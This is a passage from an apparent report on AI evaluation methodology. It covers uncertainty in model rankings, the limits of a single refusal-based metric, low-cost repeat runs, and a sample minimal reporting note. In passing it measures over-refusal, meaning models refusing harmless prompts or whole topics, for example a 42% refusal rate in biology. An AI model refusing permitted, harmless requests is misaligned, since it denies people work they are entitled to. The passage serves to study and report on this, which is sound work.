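Grok's first place by the dual-use version is also uncertain. Its lead of 0.11 over Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came second with 0.68, would be about 2.7 standard errors if the five runs on each prompt were independent. If those runs always agreed, each group would amount to 47 observations instead of 235, and the lead would be only 1.2 standard errors, before adjusting for both models having answered the same prompts. The second figure is probably closer for the Claude models, since even two different versions, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, gave different results on only 6 of 703 matched runs.

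J also gives both kinds of mistake the same weight. A model that refuses every harmful prompt and a third of the harmless ones has the same J as a model that refuses two thirds of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. The difference would matter to a hospital or a biosecurity agency. J also counts only refusals, so it ignores the content of the other responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help on 64% of the dual-use prompts, which could mean anything from a detailed protocol with a warning to harmless background. A safety report therefore needs the two refusal rates behind J, the source of the labels, and some measure of what the model provided when it didn't refuse.

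### Cost and the minimum set

Five runs cost about five times as much as one, and NAAIMES leaves open what an evaluator with little money should prioritise. The rest of the report adds much less expense, since counting outcomes takes a few lines of code and someone can check 100 refusal labels by hand in an afternoon. An evaluator who can afford only one full run could repeat 40 of the 200 items, which adds 20% to the cost and gives a rough idea of how often marks and refusals change between runs.

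A more serious objection is that so many numbers would confuse readers, who want to know which model is better. A long report also gives a developer more figures to choose from for its press release. Choosing one headline number before the runs start would address both problems. Inspect lets test writers declare one and records it in the log. If the declared metric isn't in the results, the software gives a warning and falls back to its default, so it's worth checking which metric it used.

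The headline shouldn't stand alone, because no single score can tell readers how often the model refused. Vals AI's paired scores for Claude Fable 5 were easy enough to read, and they prevented a misunderstanding of nearly 40 points. Three counts do even better. From the total number of responses, the number refused and the number correct, a reader can work out the all-items score, the answered-only score and the bounds. For the worked example, the minimum fits in a short note:

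> We tested model version X through the developer's API on 1–2 December 2026. We used the default temperature and top-p, medium effort and no fallback, and we did not resend refused requests. We ran each of the 200 items five times and averaged the results. Of the 1,000 responses, 616 were correct and 120 were refusals, 35 by the model and 85 by its filter. We identified refusals using stop codes and a judge model. Counting refusals as failures, the score was 61.6%, with a 95% interval for new items of 56–67%.

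The system prompt, the full refusal definition and the response table can go in an appendix or a linked file. For a voted score, the note itself needs the rule for ties and invalid answers. If refusals cluster in one topic or group, the note needs the refusal rate for each, which in the worked example is 2% for physics and 42% for biology.
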